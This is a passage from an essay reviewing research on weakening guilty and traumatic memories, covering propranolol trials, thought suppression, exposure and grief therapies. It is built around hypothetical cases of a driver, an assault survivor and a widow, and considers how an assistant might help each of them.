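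### Keeping one's own wrongs out of mind

People don't need a drug to avoid thinking about what they have done. For *EEG evidence that morally relevant autobiographical memories can be suppressed*, Satish, Hellerstedt and colleagues (2022) asked 34 students to describe ten occasions when they had acted wrongly, for example by lying or hurting someone, and ten when they had acted well. The students gave each memory a short title. The next day they saw each title 16 times. If the title was green, they had to recall the event, and if it was red, they had to look at the title and keep the event out of mind.

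Memories of wrongdoing came to mind in 20% of the attempts to suppress them, compared with 17% for memories of good deeds. The students improved with practice, and the figure for both kinds of memory combined fell from 25% in the first half of the task to 12% in the second. But in a memory test afterwards, the researchers found no significant effect of suppression on what the students remembered.

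*Memory control immediately improves unpleasant emotions associated with autobiographical memories* (Satish, Hellerstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 135 students that also measured how people felt. When a title was red, 53 students simply kept the memory out of mind, 35 imagined a safe place such as a beach, and 47 imagined a better outcome, such as making up with a friend they had bullied. All three groups felt better when they avoided a memory of wrongdoing than when they recalled one. Those who simply suppressed the memory felt roughly neutral, while those who imagined a safe place or a better outcome felt positive.

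By the end, however, guilt and shame had fallen about as much for the wrongs that students had repeatedly recalled as for those they had avoided. Guilt fell by an average of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, from about 3. The study had no comparison memories that students neither recalled nor avoided, so both feelings may have fallen just because students got used to the task or tired of it. Still, the result gives the driver little reason to think that he must avoid his memory to feel less guilty.

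Neither experiment measured what people did later. Satish and colleagues warn that someone who imagines a better version of events could go on lying to himself about them and use this to excuse further wrongs. They did not test whether any student did so, or whether students who felt better became more or less willing to apologise. The students were mostly healthy, and the wrongs in the later experiment were nearly seven years old on average. Probably few of the students felt guilty about anything as serious as a death.

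Other psychologists describe similar habits outside the laboratory. Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval argue in *Damping bad memories to live without concerns* (2021) that selective forgetting helps people keep a good image of themselves. According to Stanley and De Brigard (2019), people who cannot forget their wrongs may compare recent ones with older ones, so that they seem to have improved. The apparent improvement can be self-deception, but it can also be real, as it would be if the driver now locked his phone in the glove box before every journey.

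### Guilt that fits and guilt that repairs

Thousands of drivers look away from the road for a moment and get home safely. They may have been just as careless as the driver in case C, but most will soon forget it. If guilt should match only the fault, he should feel no worse than they should. Hardly anyone believes this, because he killed a man. But the death does not show that he was more reckless than they were, let alone that he is a murderer. He can reasonably feel deep sorrow about the death and guilt about his carelessness, without the self-hatred that might suit someone who had killed on purpose.

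Guilt also differs in what it leads people to do. It might lead the driver to tell the police the truth, apologise and change how he drives, or to stop eating, avoid his own children and believe that he deserves to die. Guilt of the right strength can still be useless if it only keeps him awake, while exaggerated guilt might lead him to spend years campaigning for safer roads. An assistant therefore has to find out how his guilt is affecting him as well as whether it is excessive.

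He may feel that punishing himself makes amends to the cyclist's family, but they gain nothing from his insomnia. They may understandably want him to suffer. They can reasonably expect a proper investigation and whatever penalty a court decides on, but it is much harder to see why he would also owe them nightmares.

### What the driver can ask for

The driver owes the family a truthful account of how the cyclist died and whatever compensation the law requires, most of which an insurer may pay. He also owes them an apology if they want one, and should leave them alone if they don't. He owes other people on the road more careful driving.

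An assistant can help him with much of his distress without affecting any of this. It can help him sleep, question his belief that he is a murderer, and help him stop going over the collision every night. Writing down what happened, once and in full, might help him stop and would preserve the facts, but he should speak to a lawyer first because his account could become evidence. If he is thinking of suicide, the assistant should urge him to get help from a person immediately.

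Erasing the memory would be different, because the cyclist's family could have an interest in it long after the trial. Five years later, the cyclist's daughter might want to know whether her father said anything before the ambulance came, and the driver may be the only person who can tell her. A recorded statement would help only if someone had thought to ask the driver about this. For similar reasons, an assistant should not help him delete the messages he sent that afternoon, though it could hide news stories about the crash on his phone.

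It should not offer him false comfort either. If he told the police or his insurer that the cyclist swerved, the family could lose compensation and never learn the truth.

Suppose the driver could remember every fact and lose only his guilt. He could still testify, pay compensation and drive carefully. But an apology expresses remorse, and the victim's family could reasonably feel cheated if they learned that he had taken a pill to get rid of his. Yet if he feels too guilty to open a letter from the family, he may need some relief before he can reply and apologise. This is a good reason to reduce his guilt, but not to remove it before he has faced them.

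His request would be more troubling if he had been reading messages when he hit the cyclist and had told the police he was watching the road. Guilt might then be his only motive for correcting the lie. An assistant should still help him sleep and stay safe, but it should not try to soothe the guilt. It could tell him that the guilt seems to be about something he can still put right, and encourage him to talk to a lawyer about how to do it.

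If he has told the truth, apologised where the family would accept it and changed how he drives, his guilt serves much less purpose. An assistant could then help him ease it, even if the family never forgives him. He might still feel sorrow on each anniversary of the collision, and he would have little reason to want that sorrow removed.

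## Whether traumatic memories can be weakened, and whether that helps

The survivor in case B has no duty to keep her nightmares, and even the President's Council on Bioethics sees a strong case for relieving memories that ruin a life. But that doesn't settle whether anyone can weaken a memory that is two years old. Researchers have tested propranolol on patients to find out. They have also tried to weaken memories without drugs, using therapy, practice at not thinking about the memories, and a video game.

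### How fear strengthens a memory

A frightened body releases adrenaline, which helps the brain store what just happened. *Involvement of the amygdala in memory storage* (1996) reviews experiments that trace this effect to the amygdala. Adrenaline improves rats' memory if they receive it just after learning a task, but not if researchers have damaged the amygdala. Drugs that stimulate beta receptors, the sites on cells where adrenaline acts, also improve memory when infused into the amygdala. The amygdala seems to strengthen storage in other parts of the brain. People's brains probably work similarly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *‘Significance and Remembrance’ Revisited*, brain scans show that people remember emotional material better if their amygdala was more active while they learned it.

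Propranolol blocks beta receptors, which would explain why Larry Cahill's volunteers remembered a tragic slide story no better than a dull one. The drug apparently has to reach the brain to do this. Pitman, Sanders and colleagues (2002) point out in *Pilot Study of Secondary Prevention of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder with Propranolol* that nadolol, a beta-blocker that cannot pass from the blood into the brain, does not have the same effect. Adrenaline's effect on memory is normally useful, but Roger Pitman suggested in 1989 that PTSD develops when a victim releases so much adrenaline that both the memory and the fear attached to it become too strong.

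A drug could interfere with a traumatic memory at two points, either during consolidation, in the first hours after an assault, or during reconsolidation, when the survivor recalls the assault years later. Many researchers think the brain must make new proteins to restabilise a recalled memory and that propranolol indirectly hinders this, though they don't fully understand how the drug would work in humans. If they are right, the survivor's brain would store the memory again without the alarm that came with it.

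### Propranolol in the first hours

Pitman and colleagues tested treatment at the earlier point in 41 emergency department patients, most of whom had been in road accidents. All had a heart rate of at least 80 beats a minute on arrival. Within six hours of the event, 18 started taking propranolol and 23 a placebo, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who had which. The patients took the pills four times a day for ten days and then gradually stopped.

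A month later, 2 of the 11 propranolol patients who came back had PTSD, compared with 6 of the 20 on placebo. With so few patients, this difference could easily be due to chance. By three months, average symptom scores were almost the same (21.1 with propranolol and 20.5 with placebo) because most people in both groups had recovered.

The researchers then played each patient a recording that described the event in the patient's own words, and measured heart rate, sweating and muscle tension. Six of the 14 placebo patients reacted as people with PTSD typically do, but none of the 8 propranolol patients did. We would expect this if the drug had blunted their memories. But fewer than half of the patients who started propranolol took this test, and those who didn't may have been doing worse.

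Even with a better drug, doctors could not tell so early who needs it, which is the problem the Council raised about the murder witness. *Influence of early stress on memory reconsolidation* puts the probability of PTSD at 46% for women after rape (higher than Farahany's figure of about a third) and 9% for women after an accident. About half of those who develop PTSD recover within three months.

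### Propranolol for old memories

For the survivor, those first hours passed two years ago. Alain Brunet and colleagues developed a treatment for memories like hers that combines propranolol with deliberate recall. In their first trial, described in *Pharmacological enhancement of exposure-based treatment in PTSD*, 19 patients with chronic PTSD went over their trauma in one session and then took propranolol or a placebo. *Propranolol, post-traumatic stress disorder, and intensive care* reports that a week later, those who had taken propranolol showed weaker bodily reactions to reminders of the trauma.

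*Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy* (Brunet, 2018) reports a larger trial of 60 adults with long-standing PTSD. Once a week for six weeks, they took propranolol or a placebo and recalled their trauma 90 minutes later. *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD* describes the sessions in more detail. In the first, patients wrote a present-tense account of the worst moments, including at least five bodily sensations. In the other five, they read it aloud to a therapist for 10 to 20 minutes, as if they were back in the event.

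Patients on propranolol improved more than those on placebo. Their scores fell by nearly 15 points more on a questionnaire that runs from 17 to 85. On a separate scale rated by clinicians, the difference was 11.5 points. But according to NEJM Journal Watch, only 15 patients in each group completed the full course. The benefit seemed to last six months, although Psychiatric News' *Propranolol Combined With Reactivation Therapy May Reduce PTSD Symptoms* notes that the researchers had follow-up data on only 14 people.

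Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues repeated the treatment with 66 patients at three French hospitals (*Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD*, 2021). This time propranolol made no difference. Questionnaire scores fell by 17.1 points with the drug and 18.9 with the placebo. A week after the last session, 61% of the propranolol group and 66% of the placebo group no longer had PTSD. Only four patients in each group had dropped out by then, which makes this result more reliable than Brunet's.

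The two trials differ mainly in how well the placebo patients did. Their questionnaire scores fell by nearly 19 points in France but only 5 in Brunet's trial. Roullet and colleagues suggest that their patients benefited from recalling the trauma repeatedly in a safe place with sympathetic staff. That is plausible, but the trial had no group that came to the hospital without recalling the trauma, so some patients may have improved because of the attention or the passing of time.

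The disagreement is also smaller on the clinicians' ratings in Brunet's trial. Researchers often measure improvement by dividing a group's average change by the spread of its scores, and count 0.8 or more as large. By this measure, Brunet's placebo patients improved by only 0.55 on the questionnaire but by 1.25 on the clinicians' ratings, where patients on propranolol improved by 1.76. So recall with a placebo seems to have helped in both trials, and the dispute is about how much propranolol adds.

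Roullet and colleagues did find one later difference. Among patients who had severe symptoms at the start, those on propranolol kept improving over the next three months, while those on placebo got slightly worse. But this analysis was exploratory and covered about 30 people, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. Among patients with milder symptoms, final scores tended to be better in the placebo group.

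Neither trial cleanly tests reconsolidation theory. Propranolol takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak in the blood, so patients have to take it before they recall the event for it to be active in time. It could then make the recall itself less upsetting, and any benefit might come from that.

### Pooling the trials

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment*, pooled seven studies with 251 participants and found a relative risk of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). If 40 in every 100 people in the comparison groups had a bad outcome, this would mean 26 in every 100 on propranolol, with a range of 18 to 37 across the confidence interval.

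The average is less encouraging than it looks because it combines studies with different aims. Some were meant to prevent PTSD in people who had just arrived at a hospital, and others to treat people who had lived with it for months or years. The comparison groups also differed. In a study in Nepal, the comparison group took paroxetine, an antidepressant, and both groups improved. In an early French study, 1 of 11 people on propranolol developed PTSD, compared with 3 of 8 who took neither medication nor a placebo that might have raised their hopes.

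The paper also contains errors. Li and colleagues write that 307 articles met their criteria, but also that they excluded 514 of the 521 they found, which would leave seven. Their table of seven studies lists only six. The table gives the dose in the Brunet and Roullet trials as 1.67 milligrams, but patients took 1.67 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is more than 100 milligrams for most adults.

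Some of the mistakes make propranolol look better than it did in the original trials. Li and colleagues write that Roullet's propranolol group kept improving after treatment while the placebo group got worse, but this was true only of patients with severe symptoms. In the trial as a whole, the groups did not differ at three months. If we count everyone who still had PTSD a week after treatment, the relative risk is about 1.14, which slightly favours the placebo.

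Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic potential of propranolol in central nervous system disorders*, cite another meta-analysis of seven studies, which found that propranolol had no significant benefit for PTSD symptoms. They conclude that the evidence does not support routine use, which seems right. Propranolol may help some patients, but nobody has reliably shown that it adds much to recalling the trauma with a therapist.

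### Meeting the spider again

Research on phobias suggests that what people do after treatment matters too. In an earlier study by Marieke Soeter and Merel Kindt, people who feared spiders looked at a tarantula for two minutes and then took propranolol. They soon approached spiders they had avoided, but did not report less fear until a check three months later.

In *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention*, Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025) studied how this later change came about. They recruited 69 people with spider phobia, who stood in front of an open terrarium while a researcher sprayed the tarantula with water to make it move. Afterwards, two groups took propranolol and one took a placebo. The placebo group and one propranolol group met spiders again two days later, and the other propranolol group waited four weeks.

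At first, the people on propranolol did no better than those on placebo. Over the following year, those who had taken propranolol and encountered spiders again after two days became less afraid than the placebo group and avoided tarantulas less. Those who had waited four weeks did not get this benefit. The trial had no placebo group that also waited four weeks, so it cannot show whether propranolol had any effect on them.

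If the drug had removed the fear from the memory, the delay should not have mattered. Peters and colleagues think people may need to discover, soon after treatment, that they can now stand near a spider, so that they stop thinking of themselves as someone who has to run away. For the survivor, a comparable step might be to walk down a street she has been avoiding, in daylight and with a friend. But this is a guess, since a fear of spiders is much simpler than PTSD after an assault.

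### Going back to the memory on purpose

The established treatments for PTSD also have patients return to the memory, usually without a drug. In exposure therapy, a therapist first explains why avoiding the memory may keep the fear going. The patient then describes the event in detail, staying with the worst moments, and repeats this over several sessions. She may also start going to safe places she has avoided since the event.

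Niczyporuk (2025) sets out the reasoning behind this in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*. Someone who always avoids her memory of an assault, for example, never finds out whether her fears about the memory are accurate and never gets used to it. The memory also stays cut off from the rest of what she knows, including the fact that the assault is over. As long as her mind treats the assault as a present threat, it keeps reminding her of it.

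Cognitive therapy works more directly on beliefs. The survivor might say that nobody can be trusted, or that she should have fought back. The therapist asks what the evidence is and whether she would judge a friend the same way. Together they reappraise the belief, looking for one that is more accurate.

In imagery rescripting, the patient recalls the event up to an unbearable moment and then imagines it going differently. A survivor might picture her present self walking in with two police officers and leading her younger self away. The therapist first has to identify the unbearable moment, or "hot spot". The therapists in *A brief treatment for veterans with PTSD* did this using the content of veterans' intrusive memories. They also asked the veterans to drop habits such as distracting themselves while recalling the hot spots.

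Rescripting doesn't have to conflict with the demand for truthful memory. A patient who imagines the police coming knows that they never did, and the new scene can express something true, such as that she deserved help. It would be objectionable if she came to believe the scene had happened.

Clinical guidelines recommend exposure therapy as a first choice for PTSD, and Niczyporuk writes that studies have repeatedly found it effective. Rescripting may work quickly. *Reconsolidation of Traumatic Memories Using Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of 19 trials, covering PTSD and other conditions, in which two-thirds found significant improvement within three sessions. Antidepressants do less well. Roullet and colleagues cite findings that 43% of PTSD patients do not respond adequately to the most common type, and that its advantage over placebo is small, with an effect size of 0.23. In their own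 trial, the effect size was above 1 for patients in both arms. Comparing these figures overstates the advantage of recall, though, because 0.23 measures only what the drug adds to a placebo, while the figures from their trial include all the change over six weeks.

A considerable share of patients drop out of therapy, especially exposure therapy, because it is so distressing. Those who finish often still have some symptoms, and the benefits can fade. Many patients never receive exposure therapy at all. In one study of anxiety treatment in the community, fewer than 5% received any therapy based on exposure. Burback, Brémault-Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, report that physical and sexual assault predict more severe and lasting PTSD and a poorer response to treatment. They suggest that shame, guilt, anger and disgust may be part of the reason.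 If so, survivors of assault may need treatment for more than fear.

### Talking too soon

In the 1980s, the idea that going back to a memory might help even more the next day than after two years led to a treatment called Critical Incident Stress Debriefing. It was meant to prevent PTSD by having people discuss a traumatic event and their reactions to it soon after it happened, often in a single session.

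Niczyporuk reports that several studies found debriefing useless or harmful, and that the latest meta-analysis also found no benefit. The World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence do not recommend debriefing.

One explanation is that the memory is still consolidating, and going over every detail strengthens it. Another is that one session stirs up the fear but ends before it can subside. There may also be little for debriefing to improve, since many people recover without help. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from the trials, but the results are still a reason for an assistant not to press someone for details on the night of an assault. If she wants to talk, it can listen without leading her through the event step by step.

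### Pushing the memory away

Many therapists advise patients not to push painful thoughts away, because they believe the thoughts will come back more strongly. Much of the evidence for this comes from an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, in which people tried for several minutes not to think about a white bear. Afterwards, when they could think about anything, they thought about white bears more often than people who had not tried to suppress the thought.

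Niczyporuk argues that this rebound is much less certain than people usually assume. Three meta-analyses found a small to medium effect on average, but in the most recent one, 46% of the results went in the opposite direction. The effect was no longer significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies with striking results to get published. Questionnaire studies have also linked suppression to depression, anxiety and PTSD, but the usual questionnaire mixes items about trying to avoid thoughts with items about having unwanted ones. When researchers separate the two, the link to mental illness comes mostly from having unwanted thoughts, which is part of the definition of these illnesses.

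In another kind of experiment, people learn pairs of words. They then see the first word of some pairs many times and have to avoid thinking of the second. Later they remember these second words less well than those from pairs they learned but did not see again. Brain scans suggest that the front of the brain reduces activity in the hippocampus, which retrieves memories. Researchers can reproduce this forgetting fairly easily in healthy people. Satish and colleagues used a version of this method with memories of wrongdoing.

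Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested whether practising thought suppression could improve mental health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults in 16 countries listed events they feared might happen, each with a reminder word. Over three days of online training, 61 practised suppressing some of these fears and 59 practised with neutral events. They looked at each reminder for four seconds, recognised what it referred to, and then stopped themselves from imagining the event. They did this 36 times for each event.

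There was no sign of a rebound, as only 1 of the 120 participants remembered more details of the suppressed events after the training than before. People who had suppressed their fears remembered them less well, found them less vivid and felt less anxious about them, compared with fears they had not practised on. Their mental health also improved more than that of the people who had suppressed neutral events.

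Three months later, participants remembered the fears they had suppressed just as well as the ones they had not. They were still less depressed than at the start, but the two groups as a whole no longer differed on a combined measure of mental health. Participants who were more anxious or had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress kept more of their gains. The training may therefore have helped somewhat without causing lasting forgetting, perhaps because people learned that they could stop a frightening thought. Most participants said they had kept using the technique.

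This is good evidence against the claim that suppression always backfires, but weaker evidence that the survivor should try it. Participants suppressed fears about the future rather than memories of past events like hers. Only 11 of the people who suppressed their fears probably had PTSD, judging by a questionnaire about the pandemic. In studies with word pairs, people with mental health problems show no reliable forgetting on average. Niczyporuk also describes a study of people who had been through a trauma, in which only those without PTSD could suppress memories. Poor control over memory might help cause PTSD, or months of intrusive memories might weaken that control.

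Suppression also gets harder when people are short of sleep, and the survivor cannot deliberately suppress anything during her nightmares. Niczyporuk thinks people with PTSD may do better to avoid suppression if they still have intrusive memories despite using it, but Mamat and Anderson would like therapists to be more open to it. The survivor could reasonably push the memory aside during a meeting at work, provided she doesn't rely on this as her treatment.

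Mamat and Anderson's participants faced each reminder and stopped the thought that followed, so their results don't justify avoidance in general. Someone who avoids every reminder never gets this practice, and the avoidance restricts her life.

### Video games and sleep

Flashbacks consist largely of images, and a person can hold only so many images in mind at once. In the first hours after a trauma, some researchers therefore ask people to play Tetris, a video game in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. The game should compete with the images while the memory is consolidating, so that fewer return later. In theory, the person should still remember the facts and be able to describe the event or testify about it.

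Most of the early evidence came from volunteers who watched distressing films. More recent trials have involved people who had been through real traumas, and Niczyporuk reports that intrusive memories fell by more than 60% in some of these trials. But when several laboratories jointly tried to replicate the effect, the results did not always support the theory or show a lasting benefit. Tetris is cheap and almost certainly safer than ten days of propranolol, so even a modest effect would be useful. The survivor's memory, however, consolidated long ago, so the method would depend on reconsolidation, and she would have to bring the worst image to mind before playing.

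Other researchers are trying to weaken memories during sleep. While a person is awake, they link a sound first to an unpleasant memory and then to something pleasant. They play the sound quietly while the person sleeps, hoping the pleasant memory will compete with the unpleasant one. This is still mainly laboratory work, and remembering pictures seen the day before is very different from remembering an assault two years ago.

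### What the treatments change

The objections to losing the facts of a memory differ from those to losing its feeling, so it matters which part a treatment changes. If a treatment only stops the memory from coming back involuntarily, it is hard to see how either kind of objection could apply, because an assault survivor could still recall the assault whenever she chose and be horrified by it.

| Treatment | Feeling | Unwanted return | Memory for facts |
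|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol within hours | Weaker bodily reactions in one small trial | No clear benefit | May lose some detail |
| Propranolol with recall | Weaker, but often as much with placebo | Symptoms improve, but often as much with placebo | Probably little change |
| Trauma-focused therapy | Weaker | Less frequent | Not a target of the treatment |
| Suppression practice | Weaker for feared events at first | Poor results in PTSD | Some forgetting, which may not last |
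| Tetris within hours | Less clear | Less frequent in several trials | Should stay intact |

The best direct evidence on old traumatic memories comes from *Specific properties changes of traumatic memory in PTSD patients after multiple reactivations* (Taïb, Birmes and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 46 adults with long-standing PTSD answered 19 questions about their memory of the trauma before and after six weeks of recalling it with either propranolol or a placebo. After treatment, the two groups' answers did not differ. In both groups, the patients whose PTSD improved most also tended to find the memory less intense and to feel less as if they were travelling back to the event.

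The feeling of travelling back to the event is a mistake about time, so losing it makes the memory more accurate. The drop in intensity is closer to what the Council fears. But intensity fell about as much with a placebo, so the drop seems to come largely from recalling the event repeatedly, or from something else the groups had in common. Anyone who objects to the drop would also have to object to six weeks of reading one's story aloud to a sympathetic listener, which is close to the Council's own advice that people confront their memories with the help of others.

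The research hasn't settled whether treatment makes survivors think the attack was less wrong, which was one of the Council's questions. The standard symptom questionnaires cover nightmares, avoidance and distress, but not this judgment, so a treatment could count as a complete success in a trial even if the survivor had come to think of the assault as minor. This seems unlikely after therapy, where patients spend hours describing what was done to them and a woman who stops blaming herself may well become angrier with her attacker, but researchers could easily check by asking patients how wrong they think the attack was.

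None of these methods can remove one memory and leave all others untouched. Losing facts is a more realistic worry with drugs than with therapy. Cahill's volunteers lost some detail, and in another laboratory study, people who took propranolol after recalling unpleasant pictures remembered them less accurately but remembered neutral ones as well as before. Taïb and colleagues found no sign of a difference in patients, but they relied on self-ratings, which cannot show whether someone has forgotten a detail such as the colour of a car. Suppression may also weaken other memories. Niczyporuk describes an "amnesic shadow", in which people remember less of whatever else they saw around the time they were suppressing a thought.

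### The survivor after two years

The survivor asked to have the memory erased, and no tested treatment can do that. She might have a good chance of losing much of the terror and sleeping better, but she would still know what happened.

She first needs to find out what is wrong. Under the American criteria that Burback and colleagues set out, a PTSD diagnosis requires four kinds of symptoms lasting at least a month. Nightmares about the assault count as one of these, intrusion. A clinician would also ask whether she avoids reminders, whether her beliefs or mood have become more negative, and whether she is easily startled, irritable or constantly on guard. If she has only the nightmares, she may need treatment focused on sleep.

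If she does have PTSD, she has little reason to wait for it to pass. About a third of people with the disorder still have symptoms after three years or more, and she is well past the early months in which many recover. The obvious first step is a trauma-focused therapy with a trained therapist. She should know beforehand that it will probably be upsetting, that some people stop for this reason, and that assault survivors tend to respond less well than others. She may prefer rescripting if she cannot bear to describe the assault at length, or get more from cognitive therapy if she mostly feels ashamed.

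It would be reasonable for her to discuss propranolol with a doctor if therapy had failed or she could not face it without help, but trying the drug alone would be a bad idea. Roullet and colleagues excluded people with asthma, low blood pressure or certain heart problems, because the drug can be dangerous for them. The treatment also depends on recalling the event in a safe setting while the drug is active, so taking a leftover pill at bedtime would not reproduce it.

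If a criminal case is open, she should tell her therapist as well as her lawyer. Germaneau, Rannou and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Management Through Reconsolidation Therapy on Fibromyalgia Syndrome*, tried recall with propranolol on a small group of women with PTSD and chronic pain, and excluded women involved in legal proceedings about their trauma. Patients in that treatment write down the event and may add distressing details from week to week. A defence lawyer could ask why the later versions differ from the first, which is a further reason to record her testimony before treatment starts.

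## Which grieving people benefit from treatment

In trauma therapy, the survivor in case B would revisit the assault in her mind, and in the best-tested therapy for grief, mourners likewise revisit the death. But most bereaved people recover without this therapy, and the widow in case A, whose husband died three weeks ago, has good reason to expect that she will too.

### How grief usually runs

At first, grief moderately disrupts people's moods, health and relationships. According to *Prevalence and Co-Occurrence of Psychiatric Conditions Among Bereaved Adults*, this acute stage generally ends within a year. Sadness may still return on a birthday decades later, but by then most people are working, sleeping and seeing friends.

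Researchers track bereaved people's grief over time and group those whose symptoms change in similar ways. *Comorbid Prolonged Grief, PTSD, and Depression Trajectories for Bereaved Family Surrogates* describes how relatives fared from 6 to 24 months after a patient died in intensive care. The most common course was resilience, with symptoms staying low throughout. Another group began with more severe grief and improved, and a third was still grieving intensely at the end. Resilience was also the most common course in two earlier studies, one of people whose relatives had died in a disaster.

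Some researchers suspect that such studies overestimate resilience. In *Psychosocial resilience surrounding age-typical losses among older adults in Sweden*, which covers 25 years, only about a third of people returned to high satisfaction with their lives after a loss. Satisfaction declined in 46% and never recovered in another 24%. But older people also become less satisfied for other reasons, such as illness, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of them had a grief disorder.

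Estimates of how many mourners develop prolonged grief disorder vary between studies and with the cause of death. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* cites a pooled figure of 9.8%, from 14 studies of 8,035 adults who had mostly lost someone to a nonviolent death. Single studies range from 2% in Israel to 25.4% in the Netherlands. De Lang, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Treating prolonged grief disorder with CBT for insomnia*, put the figure at 3–4% of bereaved adults. Berglund and colleagues report rates of up to 10% after natural deaths and up to 50% after suicides, homicides and accidents.

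### The diagnosis and its critics

The American criteria require a year of grief, constant yearning and at least three of eight other symptoms. *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder* (Gang, Kocsis and colleagues, 2021) lists these as disbelief, numbness, loneliness, avoidance of reminders, a feeling that part of oneself has died, intense anger or sorrow, difficulty getting on with life, and a sense that life is meaningless. Two mourners could both qualify without sharing any of these eight symptoms.

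Three weeks after a death, many people would have most of the symptoms on this list. They become signs of a disorder when they last much longer and still disrupt the person's life, beyond what her culture would regard as normal. Critics therefore suspect that the diagnosis treats love as an illness once it has lasted past a deadline. Eisma (2023), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, argues that the evidence that the disorder is distinct from normal grief has an important gap. The criteria have also changed several times, so findings about people who met an older version may not apply to those who meet the current one. Eisma also discusses worries that the diagnosis could stigmatize mourners and encourage companies to develop drugs with side effects.

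The psychiatrist Katherine Shear, who developed the best-known therapy for prolonged grief, replies that the condition is serious and often disabling. In Columbia School of Social Work's *Groundbreaking Study Confirms That Complicated Grief Is Not Depression* ("complicated grief" is an older name for much the same condition), she says that it differs from depression in its symptoms and in how it responds to treatment. A depressed person typically feels worthless and takes no pleasure in anything, while someone with prolonged grief mainly longs for the dead person and cannot accept the death.

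This is a good reason not to treat every unhappy widow for depression, but it doesn't answer Eisma's point about normal grief. There may be no sharp line between normal grief and the disorder. The threshold for high blood pressure is also partly a convention, and doctors still treat people above it because treatment helps them. The diagnosis also doesn't have to treat love as the illness. Two widows may have loved their husbands equally, but only the one who can no longer work or bear company after eighteen months would meet the criteria.

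### What grief therapy does

Psychologists think some ways of coping keep grief going. *Mindfulness in Adaptation to Bereavement* (Sun, Schroevers and colleagues, 2025) describes two. One is avoiding reminders, which may prolong grief much as it prolongs PTSD. The other is rumination, because a widow who spends every evening asking why the doctors missed her husband's tumour may be avoiding the fact that he is dead. Beliefs also matter. The questionnaire used in *Supporting those bereaved by cancer* (Smith, Thew and colleagues, 2025) covers the fear of losing one's connection to the dead person, which could make a mourner reluctant to feel better.

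Shear's therapy has 16 weekly sessions. In the first three, the patient describes her relationship with the dead person and how she has lived since the death. She starts a daily record of her grief, sets goals, and brings someone close to her to one of the sessions.

Sessions four to nine deal with the loss most directly. The patient imagines herself back at the time of the death and describes what happened, and between sessions she goes to places she has avoided. She also works with memories and photographs. After a review in the tenth session, the last six sessions include an imagined conversation with the dead person. A widow might tell her husband she is sorry she was out of the room when he died, then say what she thinks he would answer.

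Other versions, such as Berglund and colleagues' online course, follow a similar plan. Its therapists spent about half an hour a week on written feedback for each participant. Symptoms fell, but only 10 of the 14 participants completed the questionnaires after treatment. There was also no comparison group, so the participants might have improved without the course.

In all these versions, the patient faces her loss, and she may well feel worse for a while. This might surprise a widow who asks an assistant to make her grief stop. The therapy is meant to help her pay attention to her husband and their marriage, not to make her forget him or care less about him. Cholbi thinks grief has the same purpose.

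### How well it works

*Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear, Reynolds and colleagues, 2016) tested grief therapy on 395 adults at four American medical centres. Half had been bereaved for more than 2.3 years, two-thirds also had major depression, and more than half had wished to be dead at some point since the loss. The researchers randomly assigned them to citalopram (a common antidepressant) or a placebo, each with or without the therapy. After 20 weeks, clinicians who did not know who had received therapy judged whether each person's grief was much improved.

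| Treatment | Much improved | Still had suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 54.8% | 19.0% |
| Citalopram | 69.3% | 17.7% |
| Grief therapy and placebo | 82.5% | 6.7% |
| Grief therapy and citalopram | 83.7% | 3.5% |

Among people on placebo, about 28 more in every 100 improved if they also had therapy. The antidepressant citalopram did not significantly improve grief with or without therapy, though it reduced depression in people having therapy. Shear and colleagues still think an antidepressant might help some mourners who cannot get therapy, because the results favoured citalopram slightly and many participants missed their assessments.

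The placebo group did surprisingly well for people who had mostly been grieving for years. Besides taking a dummy pill, they regularly saw a clinician who explained prolonged grief to them and encouraged them to resume their usual activities. The therapy groups had these visits and up to about 16 more hours with a therapist, so part of their advantage could have come from the extra attention.

In *Grief-Specific Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Present-Centered Therapy*, Rosner, Rau and colleagues (2025) gave 212 adults with prolonged grief disorder one of two therapies, each with the same number of sessions. In the grief-focused therapy, patients confronted the worst moment of their loss, questioned their beliefs about the loss and did exercises such as walking to the grave. Present-centred therapy offered a supportive relationship and help with everyday problems.

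Both groups improved a great deal. Immediately after treatment, the grief-focused group was doing better by 0.31 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. A year after the trial began, the difference was 0.28 and no longer statistically significant, although the grief-focused group was less depressed. Because this follow-up was the trial's main test, the trial did not show that confronting the loss is better for grief in the long run. It also didn't show that the two treatments work equally well, since the difference had hardly shrunk. Everyone in the trial was treated, so some of the improvement in both groups may have been due to time.

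The psychologist Richard Bryant and colleagues compared grief-focused therapy with mindfulness therapy, in which patients practise tolerating painful feelings without trying to change them. As Tumolo reports in *Grief-Focused CBT May Be More Effective Than Mindfulness for Prolonged Grief Disorder*, 100 adults had 11 weekly 90-minute sessions. Both therapies reduced grief, but six months later, scores on a standard grief scale had fallen by 7.1 points more in the grief-focused group. Patients in that group had recalled memories of the dead person, questioned their beliefs and planned social activities, so we cannot tell from the trial which of these made the difference.

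*Grief-focused cognitive behavioral therapies for prolonged grief symptoms* (2024) pools 22 trials with 2,602 adults. The average effect after treatment was 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical treated person was doing better than about 74% of the comparison groups. The effect was larger at follow-up (0.90), but only seven trials measured it, and results varied considerably between trials.

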